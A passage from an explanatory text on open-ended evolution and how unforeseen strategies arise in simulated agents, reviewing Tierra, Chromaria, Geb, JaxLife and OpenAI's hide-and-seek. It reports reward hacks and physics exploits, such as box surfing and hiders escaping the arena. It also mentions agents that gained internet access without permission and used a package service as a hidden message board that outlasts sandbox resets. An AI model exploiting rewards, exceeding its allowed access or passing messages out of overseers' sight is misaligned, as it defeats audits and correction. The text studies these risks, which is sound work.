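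Avida, which Tierra inspired, also contains programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. Each new program replaces an existing one more or less at random. Without further rules, according to Standish, the organisms differ in only one characteristic, how fast they reproduce. Avida's developers therefore added a set of computational tasks and gave extra processor time to organisms that performed them. With these rewards, complexity did increase. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, credit a landmark Avida study with showing that complex behaviours can evolve from simpler ones. (Researchers have also used Avida to test metrics of novelty.)

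But someone has to write the tasks, and once organisms have mastered the last one, the rewards no longer favour further change. Soros and Stanley argue that no human designer could devise a series of tasks rich enough to continue without limit, so the organisms themselves have to create new ones.

### What might keep a world going

Artificial life researchers have proposed several conditions for novelty to continue, and three are common. The space of possible designs must be unlimited, or at least too large to exhaust. It must be possible to move through that space by a series of small changes. How well each design does must also change as organisms act on the world.

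Each instruction in Tierra was five bits long, so there were 32 different instructions. Programs could grow, but even at a fixed length of 80 instructions there were $32^{80}$, or about $10^{120}$, possible programs. Ray did not know how many of these could copy themselves, but evolution certainly did not stop because it had tried them all.

Paths are harder to provide, because evolution can reach a distant design only if every step on the way can reproduce. Ordinary machine code makes this nearly impossible, since almost any random change breaks the program. To help Tierra's language tolerate mutations better, Ray gave it only 32 instructions and let programs refer to one another by label instead of by exact address. In the four conditions for an unforeseen misaligned strategy, a large space makes $B$ large, and paths determine how much of $B$ is in $R$, the part that the search can reach.

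New behaviour can keep evolving when the conditions for success keep changing. In Tierra, organisms could benefit from running a neighbour's code only once they had neighbours with useful code, and resistance was useful only after parasites had appeared. Ray also found that parasites preserved diversity. He switched off mutation and started a community with 20 sizes of self-copying organism, and eight sizes remained after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the run with one type of parasite added and let it go slightly longer, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite.

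But a changing world does not guarantee new behaviour. A LessWrong post, *if this is just bloat why did the sham controls stay flat*, describes simulated agents that evolved alongside changing terrain and physical rules. They grew to 467 internal nodes but behaved the same way as control agents with 52. The author has no clear explanation, and this is only one informal report, but the result resembles what Standish found in Tierra, where organisms grew internally with no outward effect.

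### Taylor's three kinds of open-endedness

Whether a world has stopped producing novelty also depends on what counts as new. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, distinguishes three kinds of open-endedness by comparing what appears with the model that an observer had of the system at the start. His examples come from simulated creatures with evolving bodies:

- **Exploratory** open-endedness is a continuing supply of novelties that fit the existing model. A creature with longer legs than any before it is one example.
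- **Expansive** open-endedness requires changes to the model, but no new concepts. A creature might walk in a world where others had only slithered, which is still movement along the ground.
- **Transformational** open-endedness requires new concepts, as when a creature flies in a world where everything else stays on the ground.

Taylor's classification helps explain why some strategies are so hard to foresee. Designers could in principle list exploratory novelties by going through the combinations their model allows, though there may be far too many. This method doesn't work for transformational novelties, because the model lacks the concepts they require. Circling in a lagoon in CoastRunners is exploratory, since it involves only steering and hitting targets. Using folder names as a message board is at least expansive, and it is transformational for anyone who thought of a package service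 only as storage.

To find out where each kind comes from, Taylor breaks evolution down into three processes. An organism develops from its genes, the world determines how well it does, and it reproduces with variation. He writes the middle process as

$$(\text{lifetime},\ \text{reproduction},\ \text{mates}) = E_L(p, c_a, c_b),$$

where $p$ is the organism's body and behaviour, $c_a$ its non-living surroundings, $c_b$ the other organisms around it, and $L$ the fixed laws of the world. If none of this changes and the organisms do not interact, the population climbs to the nearest peak and stays there.

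Taylor identifies 13 routes by which organisms can prevent this. Some change how organisms reproduce, for example through better control of mutation, and others change how genes develop into bodies. These changes can free a population from a local peak, but it will still stop evolving once every organism has reached the best possible design. Only a continuing change in $E_L$ or its inputs keeps evolution going. Organisms can bring this about by altering their surroundings, as beavers do, or through arms races with other species. An intelligent species might also decide which others get to breed, as farmers do.

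All 13 routes lead only to exploratory open-endedness, in which evolution keeps moving through the space of possible designs without enlarging it. For the other two kinds of open-endedness, Taylor looks at what organisms and their world are made of.

Parts with several properties are one source of new possibilities. A structure that evolved for one purpose may also do something else, and selection can then build on that second use. Physical objects have many such properties, while the parts of most simulated organisms do only what their programmers specified. Taylor's examples of the most impressive transformational novelties in artificial systems come from physical experiments, including Bird and Layzell's circuit, whose tracks carried current and also acted as an aerial.

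Combining parts is another source of new behaviour, provided that the whole can do something its parts cannot. Instructions arranged in the right order make a new algorithm, whereas batteries connected in a row only supply more voltage. Tierra's programs have this property, yet Tierra stopped producing new behaviour. Taylor describes its environment as very impoverished, which fits his view that the laws of the world matter as well as the parts. He also suggests that designers could extend a simulated world by giving it access to the internet, for example by letting trading agents discover new sources of data. OpenAI's agents later gained internet access without permission, which enlarged their world in the same way.

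If Taylor is right, adding more of the same to an environment would produce more exploratory novelty, but not expansive or transformational novelty. For example, ten more lagoons would give a boat more places to circle, whereas a package service that can also carry messages lets agents do a different kind of thing. However, Taylor calls his suggestions about expansive and transformational novelty tentative, and he did not test them experimentally.

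### Chromaria

Soros and Stanley proposed four conditions that any open-ended world must meet, and ran experiments in a world they built, called Chromaria, where they could remove the conditions one at a time. Organisms must pass some non-trivial test, called a minimal criterion, before they can reproduce. New types of organism must create new ways of passing it. Organisms must decide for themselves how and where to interact with the world. Their potential size and complexity must be unbounded, at least in principle.

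Chromaria is a flat world with coloured borders and a white interior. Its organisms, Chromarians, have coloured bodies whose shape and pattern evolve. Each one sees a small patch of ground through a grid of 100 colour sensors and senses which way it is heading. An evolved neural network controls its movement. Each Chromarian gets one attempt to settle permanently, which Soros and Stanley call planting. If the mix of colours in its body is close enough to the mix its sensors detect, the attempt succeeds and it can reproduce. Otherwise it disappears.

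The bodies of successful Chromarians remain where they settled. At first, almost the only suitable places to settle are at the borders, but every body adds colours to the ground that may match a later Chromarian that could not have settled anywhere before. Soros and Stanley compare this to giraffes, which could not have evolved before there were trees. Chromaria has no predators, and every Chromarian that settles gets a turn to reproduce, so Chromarians do not compete directly.

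#### Making settlers invisible

In their first experiment, Soros and Stanley removed the condition that new types create new opportunities. They prevented Chromarians from sensing one another, so a settled body no longer counted as ground on which another could settle. They ran the normal and altered versions ten times each, five from each of two starting organisms, for 50,000 reproductions per run. The population spread into the interior and developed new colours in all ten normal runs, but in none of the altered runs.

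They also measured how widely Chromarians' paths varied. For the first starting organism, the average variance in position was 1,273 in normal runs and 380 in altered ones. For the second, it was 1,579 in normal runs and 625 in altered ones. These differences are statistically significant but not very surprising, since organisms will end up in more places if bodies provide new places to settle. The experiment shows that this feedback drives diversification in Chromaria, but not that diversification would have continued indefinitely.

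#### Changing the entry requirement

In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) varied how closely a Chromarian had to match the ground. They ran 50 simulations for 350,000 reproductions each. They measured diversity by dividing the possible body colours into 216 groups and counting how many groups ever appeared.

| Match required | Runs | Colour groups that appeared, on average | What happened |
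|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | Very little changed |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | Colours and behaviour changed steadily |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | Behaviour was most diverse, with less order |
| None, everyone reproduces | 10 | 216 | Initial chaos, then stagnation in every run |

Without a criterion, Chromarians lost the ability even to attempt to settle, although any attempt would have succeeded. Many crashed into walls instead. Settling no longer affected reproduction, so nothing preserved the ability against mutation. Only settled bodies change the world, so the world stopped changing once attempts stopped, though mutation presumably continued within the organisms. The problem could not be detected from the colour count, which reached its maximum in these runs too.

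A moderate criterion also sometimes produced unexpected behaviour. As the ground filled with mixed colours, some Chromarians stopped responding to what they saw. They moved in a smooth arc and settled at a certain heading, which was enough to pass the test, much as a reward hack earns a score.

#### One world is not enough

These two experiments removed the minimal criterion and the creation of new opportunities but left the other two conditions in place. Soros and Stanley argue that individual choice is necessary because, if a program had to assign organisms to suitable places, its designer would need to anticipate opportunities that do not exist yet. *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, 2018) describes a broader set of experiments, also in Chromaria, designed to validate the conditions.

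Soros and Stanley's evidence does not establish their conclusion that open-ended evolution requires creating new opportunities. Removing a feature from one world shows that this world depended on it, but another world might achieve the same effect in some other way. Someone would still need to repeat the test in worlds with different rules, as Soros and Stanley hoped to do. They also had no undisputed case of artificial open-endedness to test. Geb, a world of creatures controlled by neural networks, had passed statistical tests of continuing novelty, but researchers dispute what those tests establish. Chromaria's normal runs showed only what its designers call initial hints of open-endedness.

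Chromarians diversified without predators, direct competition or any need to build their own copies. This one example is enough to show that diversification doesn't require any of these features, although they might still matter for keeping it going over much longer periods.

### Inventions that stay in the world

Settled Chromarians change the world only with their bodies. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues argue more broadly that open-endedness requires agents to add their inventions to the environment, where later agents can encounter and build on them. Roads, for example, made cars more useful, and cars made petrol stations worth building. Each invention changes what is worth inventing next, so the designer does not have to supply an endless series of challenges.

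The theory gives a more specific version of the condition that new types must create new opportunities. It also explains why an environment can remain poor even when its agents are capable. An agent that can build things gains little from what others have built if it is all deleted at the end of each day. The paper's experiments do not test this directly. A language model writes programs that describe walking robots, but the robots do not become part of a world that others must live in.

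### What a fixed benchmark lacks

These conditions come from evolution, but most AI agents learn by training on tasks someone else chose. A fixed benchmark keeps those tasks the same so researchers can compare agents, and it starts every attempt from the same state. Such a benchmark meets only some of the conditions.

A training environment for AI agents usually allows enough possible behaviours. Even a short StarCraft battle allows an enormous number of action sequences, and an agent that can write and run its own programs has no practical limit on what it can do. A path of small, workable changes matters less than in evolution, because an agent in training can perform badly for a while without dying out, as long as something in the reward leads it onwards. *Evolution through Large Models* uses what a language model has learned about working code to propose changes to programs. These changes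 break the programs less often than random mutations do.

The minimal criterion has no exact counterpart in training, because trained agents do not reproduce. A pass mark is similar, but reward normally also favours the highest-scoring behaviour over others that pass. Soros and Stanley deliberately left this kind of ranking out of their conditions, because it can eliminate designs whose value would become clear only later. Soros and colleagues found that a stricter criterion made evolution converge, much as strong selection does. Ordinary training will therefore probably settle on a few strategies, even in a world that supports many.

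Individual choice partly carries over to benchmarks, where an agent chooses its actions but not its task, its partners or when the attempt ends.

Fixed benchmarks most clearly lack a way for agents to create lasting opportunities. CoastRunners restores the same targets for every race, and nothing a boat does affects later races. The agent's policy changes during training while the game stays the same. Once the agent has found the best strategy it can, nothing in the game leads it to look for another. Agents that learn alongside one another are an exception, because each is part of the others' environment.

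OpenAI's package service met this condition by accident, because later agents could build on notes earlier ones left there. This resembles the feedback in Chromaria, except that the agents left information instead of coloured bodies. It is only an analogy, since the agents were also learning from training and brought knowledge of their own.

Lasting changes of this kind also limit how long a safety audit remains valid, because the auditors examined the world only as it was on the day of the audit. Resetting the sandbox is not enough to restore those conditions if the agents can also write to a server outside it.

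## The size of the world, the population and the agent

Tierra, Avida and Chromaria have different rules, so we can learn little about the effect of size by comparing them. A larger world could help unforeseen strategies appear because it has room for more agents, which together produce more mutations, and because a large population is less likely to die out before a useful mutation appears. But if Taylor is right that more of the same brings only exploratory novelty, there should be limits to what size alone can produce. Three experiments with evolving agents varied size while keeping the rules the same.

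### Mining the beach

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025) describes agents that evolved on square grids from 64 × 64 to 1,024 × 1,024 cells. The agents had no reward, and the small neural network that controlled each one did not change during the agent's life. Offspring inherited a copy of their parent's network with random noise added, so whatever helped agents survive and reproduce became more common.

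An agent needs water, energy and biomass. Every action uses some water and energy. The water returns to the landscape and flows downhill, while the energy disappears. New energy grows slowly on biomass lying on the ground. Agents are made of biomass, and each needs a fixed amount to exist and must collect a surplus before it can reproduce. The total biomass in the world never changes. When an agent dies, everything it was carrying drops onto its cell.

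The simplest agents sense only their own condition and the resources in the cell they occupy. Others also have a compass that shows which of four directions they are facing, and some can see a patch of 7 × 7 cells around them. None has memory, so an agent that walks inland cannot remember the way back.

On a map called Beach, agents can find biomass on land but need the sea for water. In a typical run without a compass on the 256 × 256 grid, agents strayed onto land, failed to find their way back, and died. Their bodies moved biomass from the sea to the land, which left less for the agents still in the water. Almost all the biomass was on land by step 125,000, and the last agent died around step 185,000.

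When agents had a compass, some began to walk inland, eat, and return to the water, which Bejjani and colleagues call mining. In their example, mining started around step 150,000, and the population then stayed largely stable until the run ended at 2 million steps. As in Chromaria, the dead or settled bodies of earlier agents created an opportunity for later ones.

The researchers counted a run as mining if the free biomass on dry land fell at least 10 percent below its previous peak. They ran four simulations for each combination of grid size and sensors:

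| Grid | Starting agents | Mined, with compass | Died out, with compass | Mined, no compass | Died out, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

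(One population on the smallest grid mined and then died out, so it counts in both columns.)

Agents with a compass mined in every run in worlds of 256 × 256 or larger. Mining also appeared in half of the smallest worlds, so greater size made it more reliable. Bejjani and colleagues conclude that some behaviours appear only in sufficiently large worlds, which is too strong a claim for mining.

Even that depends on the 10 percent threshold. In the runs where agents had a compass and mined, the first mining event removed an average of 82 percent of the biomass on land in the smallest worlds, but only 14 percent in the largest. This is presumably because a larger beach extends further from the water, so much of it is too far inland for agents to reach and return. With a threshold of 20 percent, the first event would still have counted in all four runs at 256 × 256, but in only one at 512 × 512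 and none at 1,024 × 1,024. The miners in the largest worlds probably moved far more biomass in total, so whether size helped depends on whether one measures the amount moved or the share.

### Four runs, and then 192

The difference between four successes out of four in the large worlds and two out of four in the smallest could easily be chance, because four runs are very few. By the formula used earlier for clean test runs, four successes out of four are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53 percent.

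Bejjani and colleagues therefore ran a larger comparison of two grid sizes. They did 32 runs with a compass and 32 without at 512 × 512, and 64 with and 64 without at 128 × 128. They analysed these 192 runs with a Cox model, a standard method for studying how long something takes to happen. It estimates a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which an event occurs among the runs where it hasn't happened yet.

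Populations in the larger worlds began mining at about six times the rate of those in the smaller ones (ratio 6.07, 95 percent confidence interval 3.61 to 10.20) and died out at about one twenty-fifth the rate. These results are much better evidence for an effect of size than the runs in the table are. The compass had an even stronger effect on mining, with a ratio of about 35, although the confidence interval is wide (14 to 89).

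In the main text, Bejjani and colleagues contradict themselves about how world size affects the speed of discovery. They write that mining "happens sooner at smaller grid sizes", then in the next sentence that larger worlds lead to much more rapid discovery. The hazard ratio supports the second statement, so the first is probably a slip.

However, the original runs show no clear trend in speed. In the runs with a compass where mining appeared, it started after an average of about 56,000 steps on the largest grid, and after 58,000, 85,000, 58,000 and 40,000 steps on successively smaller grids. (The paper gives an average of 34,000 for the largest grid, which does not match the four times it lists.) Populations in small worlds often died out early, so the averages for those worlds leave out runs where mining would have started later.

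Extinction may also have inflated the sixfold difference. Bejjani and colleagues treated runs in which mining had not started by step 2 million as cut off at that point. If these include populations that had already died out, populations that could no longer start mining were counted as slow to start. Part of the apparent gain in speed would then come from better survival.

The research team also explains the advantage of size in terms of survival. John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, quotes Aaron Walsman, who led the study, as saying that a larger population is less likely to disappear because of an early accident and has more time to recover. On this account, a large world only has to keep agents alive until they find behaviours that are already possible.

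### Area, population and coastline

The researchers increased the number of starting agents in proportion to the number of cells, so the grids differed in both area and population. They tried to separate the two by varying the starting population on a 256 × 256 beach from 128 to 8,192 agents, all with a compass. The starting population made no significant difference to mining or extinction. Within 50,000 steps, every population had moved towards a similar size determined by the available resources.

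Adding resources without changing the area made mining more consistent and extinction rarer. When the researchers increased the share of cells that started with biomass from one sixteenth to one half, the average peak population of the surviving runs rose from 1,608 to 5,353. This suggests that the important factor is the population a world can sustain. But more biomass also makes food easier to find, which could help agents even if their numbers stayed the same. Bejjani and colleagues do not report a test of area alone, which would spread the same resources and number of agents over a larger map.

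They did change the shape of the land while keeping its size at 512 × 512. With a compass, all four populations mined on an island and on an isthmus, three mined beside a channel, and two beside a lake. The researchers suspect that the first two maps are easier because an agent that keeps walking east or west always reaches water.

Agents without a compass mined in three of four runs on the island. On the beach, they mined in none of four runs at the same size and in only one of four at four times the area. For these agents, a different coastline seems to have helped more than a larger world. The numbers are again small, but they fit what the lagoon in CoastRunners suggested, that an environment's layout can matter more than its size.

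### Is a large world just many small ones?

The results could also have a purely statistical explanation. Random fluctuations tend to cancel out in large systems, so a 512 × 512 beach might behave like the average of 16 separate 128 × 128 beaches, with no new dynamics. In that case, researchers could learn just as much by running many small worlds.

Bejjani and colleagues compared four runs at 512 × 512, 16 at 256 × 256 and 64 at 128 × 128, keeping the total number of cells and starting agents constant. When agents had a compass, the populations in all four of the largest worlds mined and survived. At the middle size, 15 of 16 mined. At the smallest, mining was unreliable and many populations died out. The researchers argue that averaging would have produced similar rates at every size, and conclude that large worlds have different dynamics from small ones.

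This argument has a gap, because a run counts as mining only if it passes a threshold. Suppose that a 512 × 512 beach really were 16 separate small ones, each with a 50 percent chance of mining. A small beach that mined lost 58 percent of its land biomass on average in the original runs. Three such patches would reduce the total by

$$\frac{3 \times 58\%}{16} \approx 11\%,$$

which is enough to pass. The chance that at least three of 16 patches mine is 99.8 percent. The large world would therefore almost always count as mining, although each small one did so only half the time. (This ignores differences in timing and the biomass that other patches keep adding to the land.) Averaging can produce the same pattern that the researchers take as evidence against it.

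A fairer test would combine the small runs in groups of 16 and apply the 10 percent threshold to each group's total biomass. The published figures give some reason to think that large beaches are different, because averaging alone would not make the share of biomass removed shrink as the world grows. Successful agents in a connected world can also spread into areas where others have died out, which they can't do between separate worlds.

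### Space that blind agents cannot use

In a second set of experiments, the map was all ocean. The agents had a compass and could attack one another, and the researchers compared agents with and without vision. This is where the populations of more than 60,000 occurred:

| Grid | Average population with vision | Average population without vision | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 63,198 | 22,788 | 2.8 |
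| 512 × 512 | 16,345 | 7,323 | 2.2 |
| 256 × 256 | 4,213 | 2,473 | 1.7 |
| 128 × 128 | 1,092 | 848 | 1.3 |

The largest of these grids has 64 times the area of the smallest. The population with vision was 58 times larger on it, but the population without vision was only 27 times larger. Blind agents tended to gather in the corners of the map instead of exploring it, and a larger map still has only four corners, so most of the additional ocean was of little use to them. The share of all biomass held inside blind agents fell from 35 percent on the smallest grid to 15 percent on the largest.

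Widening the agents' view also stopped helping beyond a certain size. On the 512 × 512 grid, agents that could see only 3 × 3 cells behaved much like blind ones, while agents that could see 9 × 9 cells did no better than those with the standard 7 × 7. Bejjani and colleagues attribute this plateau to the agents' lack of memory. An object at the edge of a wide view rarely changes what an agent should do next, and the agent forgets it a step later.

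The size of the neural network mattered too, though in this experiment a larger world partly made up for a network of the wrong size. On the 256 × 256 beach, all four populations died out when their networks had one layer and about 8,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a network's behaviour, and half died out when their networks had three layers and about 78,000 parameters. On the 512 × 512 beach, populations with either size of network mined consistently. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that good solutions are hard to find with a small network because it can do less, and with a large one because there are more possible parameter settings to search. A larger world supports more agents, so more mutations occur, and successful mutants take longer to displace everyone else.

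### Raising two limits together in Geb

Researchers used Geb to test more systematically whether the effects of a larger world and a larger network depend on each other. Geb's agents move around a square grid and interact under the control of neural networks that develop from their genes. Nobody assigns them a score, so their success depends mostly on what the other agents do. Earlier work found agents that followed, fought, fled from and mimicked one another, though researchers dispute whether Geb keeps producing novelty.

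In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon (2019) varied the length $L$ of the world's sides, which caps the population at $L^2$, and the maximum number of neurons per agent, $M$. The lengths were 10, 20, 40 and 80, so the population cap ranged from 100 to 6,400. The neuron limits were 20, 40, 80 and 160. Each of the 16 combinations had 20 runs, with billions of reproductions per run and running times measured in years.

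Channon measured an agent's complexity by counting the different genes involved in developing its neural network. For each run, Channon averaged the complexity of the most complex agent at each moment over time steps 2 million to 3 million. This average levelled off when only one of the limits increased, but when both increased together it kept rising up to the largest limits tested.

A simple formula fits this pattern closely:

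$$C = a + b \cdot \text{softmin}(\log L, \log M), \qquad \text{softmin}(x, y) = -\log(e^{-x} + e^{-y}).$$

Here $C$ is the maximum complexity, and $a$ and $b$ are constants chosen to fit the data. Softmin is a smooth version of the smaller of two numbers. Substituting the logarithms makes the formula easier to read:

$$C = a + b \log \frac{LM}{L + M}.$$

With $L = M = 20$, the fraction is 10. Raising the neuron limit to 160 while leaving the world alone brings it to 17.8, and no number of neurons can bring it above 20. Raising both limits to 80 brings it to 40. (When only the world grows, Channon uses a slightly different version that shifts $\log L$ by a constant and leaves out $a$.)

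For joint scaling, Channon also fitted a straight line to complexity against the logarithm of scale. The line explained 86 percent of the variation between runs when the world length equalled the neuron limit, 79 percent when it was half the limit and 74 percent when it was a quarter. The softmin formula is mathematically the same as this line when $L$ and $M$ grow in proportion, so its equally good fit to these runs is not separate confirmation.

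Varying each limit alone also helped to rule out two less interesting explanations. The most complex member of a larger population might be more complex simply by chance, but then a larger world alone should have kept raising the maximum complexity. A higher neuron limit might let useless genes accumulate, but then raising that limit alone should have been enough to increase complexity. The experiment does not fully rule out a combination of the two, in which more neurons make rare, highly complex agents possible and a larger population makes it likely that one is present.

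The growth is also very slow. Doubling both limits adds a fixed amount, $b \log 2$, however large they already are, and each doubling of $L$ quadruples the maximum population. Channon expects that matching the complexity of natural organisms in a feasible time will almost certainly require a faster kind of growth, and doesn't know how to get it. A more promising route may be to find out what allows evolution to make major transitions, such as the one from single cells to bodies. Such transitions would change what agents can be made of, and Taylor also looks to changes of this kind for the more radical kinds of novelty.

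"Indefinitely scalable" does not mean that complexity would rise forever. Channon varied each limit over only an eightfold range, and says the result holds to the extent evaluated so far. It is also unclear what the additional genes allowed agents to do. Channon concedes that behaviour in Geb is hard to observe, so few behaviours have been identified beyond those from earlier work. As in Tierra, measuring what is inside an agent does not reliably show how many different things it does.

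### More agents in JaxLife

The agents in *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) can do much more. They have memory, and they can send messages, alter how much food the land produces and program robots. Lu and colleagues proved that, in an infinitely large world, the robots could carry out any computation that a computer can. They also built robots by hand that patrolled, carried agents or made large areas more fertile.

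Evolved agents used the robots for something simpler. In a run with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents made diagonal stripes of productive land and travelled along them, and the robots moved along the same stripes and helped to produce food. Later the arrangement collapsed and energy use fell. The set of possible behaviours $B$ was practically unlimited in this world, but evolution reached only a small part of it, $R$.

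Lu and colleagues then varied the number of agents, up to 256, to see what additional computing power would bring. Each simulation ran for 65,536 steps on a single graphics processor. They saw no meaningful patterns with the fewest agents, but larger populations produced large-scale patterns such as the stripes.

With 256 agents, energy use rose and fell sharply because the agents exhausted their main source of food. The land became less fertile over time, which did not happen with smaller populations. Messages from other agents had almost no influence on an agent's behavior, whereas in smaller populations their influence had grown gradually. Lu and colleagues suggest that agents may have learned to ignore messages because so many came from agents behaving more or less at random.

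This is weak evidence about complexity and computing power. None of the measurements, which include energy use, fertility, eating and sensitivity to messages, is a direct measure of complexity. Lu and colleagues also warn that results can vary wildly with the starting conditions, so one population size may have done better than another by luck. But the case of 256 agents shows that a larger population can use up a world's resources without finding better strategies.

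A larger world seems to help when agents can make use of it. Blind agents gained little from a larger ocean, and in Geb, enlarging the world stopped adding complexity until the agents could also have more neurons. A researcher who enlarges an environment without changing the agents may therefore increase $B$ while barely changing $R$. There is probably no general answer to how large a world must be. Walsman says the team does not yet know whether intelligence like that of an octopus or a bird would require a huge world or could emerge in a small, well-designed one.

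### Complex behaviour is not misaligned behaviour

All three studies measured complex behaviour or complex agents, and none measured misaligned behaviour. The agents had no proxy reward to exploit and no intended task to avoid, so walking inland to eat, for example, did not go against anything the researchers wanted.

Reward hacks could become more or less common in larger worlds. A large population, like a large evaluation, has more chances to find a rare exploit. But a larger world may also make the intended behaviour easier to find, as it did for mining, and agents that do well through that behaviour may have less to gain from an exploit. Testing which effect is stronger would require giving agents a flawed reward and counting how many runs exploit it at each size.

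The counts of mining also do not measure how many other strategies appeared. Bejjani and colleagues report that watching the simulations in a three-dimensional viewer was critical for discovering mining, which was not obvious from overall statistics. They then used the 10 percent rule to measure how often mining occurred. A larger world could have produced several other strategies that nobody noticed, without changing the table.

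## Other agents as a source of new strategies

On the beach, extra agents helped mainly through their numbers, but agents can also change which strategies are worth using for everyone else. A hiding place stops being good once another agent learns to look there. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) use the word "autocurriculum" for this process, in which competing agents keep creating new tasks for one another.

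The four conditions for an unforeseen misaligned strategy treat the score of a behaviour $b$ as a fixed number, $S(b)$. With other learners around, it becomes $S(b \mid o)$, where $o$ is what the others currently do. In a game of hide-and-seek, a seeker that stops to fetch a ramp wastes time if the hiders are running about in the open, but may need the ramp if they are inside a fort:

$$S(\text{ramp} \mid \text{running}) < S(\text{chase} \mid \text{running}), \qquad S(\text{ramp} \mid \text{fort}) > S(\text{chase} \mid \text{fort}).$$

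The ramp was available before the hiders built their fort. The fort does not enlarge the set of possible behaviours $B$, but it changes which of them scores best for the seekers, so training now favours using ramps. Once the seekers can use ramps, the hiders have a new problem to solve.

### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's version of the game uses a simulated arena with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and walls whose positions vary from game to game. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move, which gives the hiders time to prepare, and nobody earns reward. At each later step, every hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite, and neither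 team is rewarded for using the boxes or ramps.

Baker and colleagues trained the agents by having them play against each other, and saw six phases:

| Phase | What the agents learned | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers follow | From early on |
| Fort building | Hiders lock boxes together, or against walls, and hide inside | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers climb over the barricades | About 100 million |
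| Ramp defence | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

The counts are rough, and elsewhere the paper gives 132 million games, or 34 hours of training, for ramp defence. Tierra's hosts and parasites went through a similar sequence of attacks and defences, although Ray had not set up two opposing teams.

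Reward is a poor measure of this progress because one team's gain is the other's loss, so both can improve while the average reward stays level. The hiders' reward was still falling after they had learned to stop surfers, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock every box. The researchers instead tracked the phases by measuring how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked.

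### Intended strategies and broken physics

The designers wanted strategies like those a person might try in the same arena. Building forts, using ramps to climb over them and putting the ramps out of reach all fit that description. Baker and colleagues had expected the last of these, ramp defence, to be the final phase.

The designers did not expect box surfing, which works because an agent can apply a force to itself whether or not it is touching the ground. If it stands on a box and grips it, the box moves too. Locking every box is within the spirit of the game, but it is worth the hiders' time only because seekers can surf. Both unexpected phases therefore depended on one unlisted feature of the environment. Without that feature, the sequence might well have stopped where the designers predicted.

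Whether seekers learned to surf also depended on their opponents. Surfing was possible from the first game, but seekers had little reason to try it until the hiders started locking the ramps far from their forts. It appeared roughly 270 million games after that. Someone who tested seekers only against simple hiders would probably have missed the flaw, however long the test ran.

The hiders also found flaws in the environment. According to Dharna and colleagues, the arena had no outer boundary in the first builds. The hiders learned that they could always win by picking up a wall and running backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers put walls around the arena and added a penalty for going too far outside it. Hiders later learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle to send it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach.

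An exploit can end an arms race if the other side cannot counter it. The hiders could counter surfing, so it led to another round. But the seekers could not counter hiders who ran away forever, and they presumably had little left to learn until the researchers intervened.

Competition can also produce surprising strategies when the physics works as intended. In one variant of the game, the seekers earned reward by collecting food, and the hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. The three hiders used the preparation time to push the two motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible, and they describe the result as "completely surprising". The strategy kept the food safe, as the hiders' reward required, but the researchers had hoped for bigger and more elaborate forts.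 The strategy requires other agents because it consists of moving and trapping them.

In hide-and-seek, the effect of adding players depended on the layout. With randomly placed walls, one hider against one seeker went through all six phases of strategy, just as larger teams did. Without walls, training with teams of one to three players led to four phases, while training with one player per side led to only two. Perhaps walls help a lone hider by providing part of a fort.

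The researchers also trained some agents without opponents, rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar states. These agents moved the boxes a lot when the reward considered only the boxes' positions, but much less when it considered the whole scene, including speeds and angles. Agents that competed learned to build without anyone having to choose which features mattered. This is evidence that opponents contributed something that a reward for novelty alone did not, although movement is a crude measure of strategy.

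Baker and colleagues acknowledge that, even with competition, the game has a limited number of strategies and agents would probably not get past the sixth phase. Once the hiders have locked every movable object, the seekers have little left to use.

### A game with two moves

An environment far simpler than this arena can still allow surprising strategies if the same players keep meeting. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a single round, a player always scores higher by defecting, but both players score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. When the game repeats, a player can reward or punish the other's earlier choices.

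Dharna and colleagues recount that agents kept defecting when they learned independently. Researchers then tried an algorithm called LOLA, in which each agent accounts for how its actions will change what its opponent learns. To the researchers' surprise, these agents arrived at tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy that cooperates first and defects only if the other player does. Agents trained with a later method found a form of extortion that game theorists had described only about a decade earlier.

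The independent learners and the LOLA agents followed the same rules but differed in their ability to influence one another. Adding a second agent to an environment therefore does not by itself produce the strategies that two agents make possible.

### Collusion in PAIRED

An autocurriculum can also include an agent that builds the environment. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, wanted a program that would create ever harder training levels for another agent. If such a level builder earns reward whenever the player fails, it can simply wall off the exit of a maze. Their method, PAIRED, therefore uses two players: a protagonist, which the researchers want to train, and an antagonist. On a level with settings $\theta$, the level builder earns

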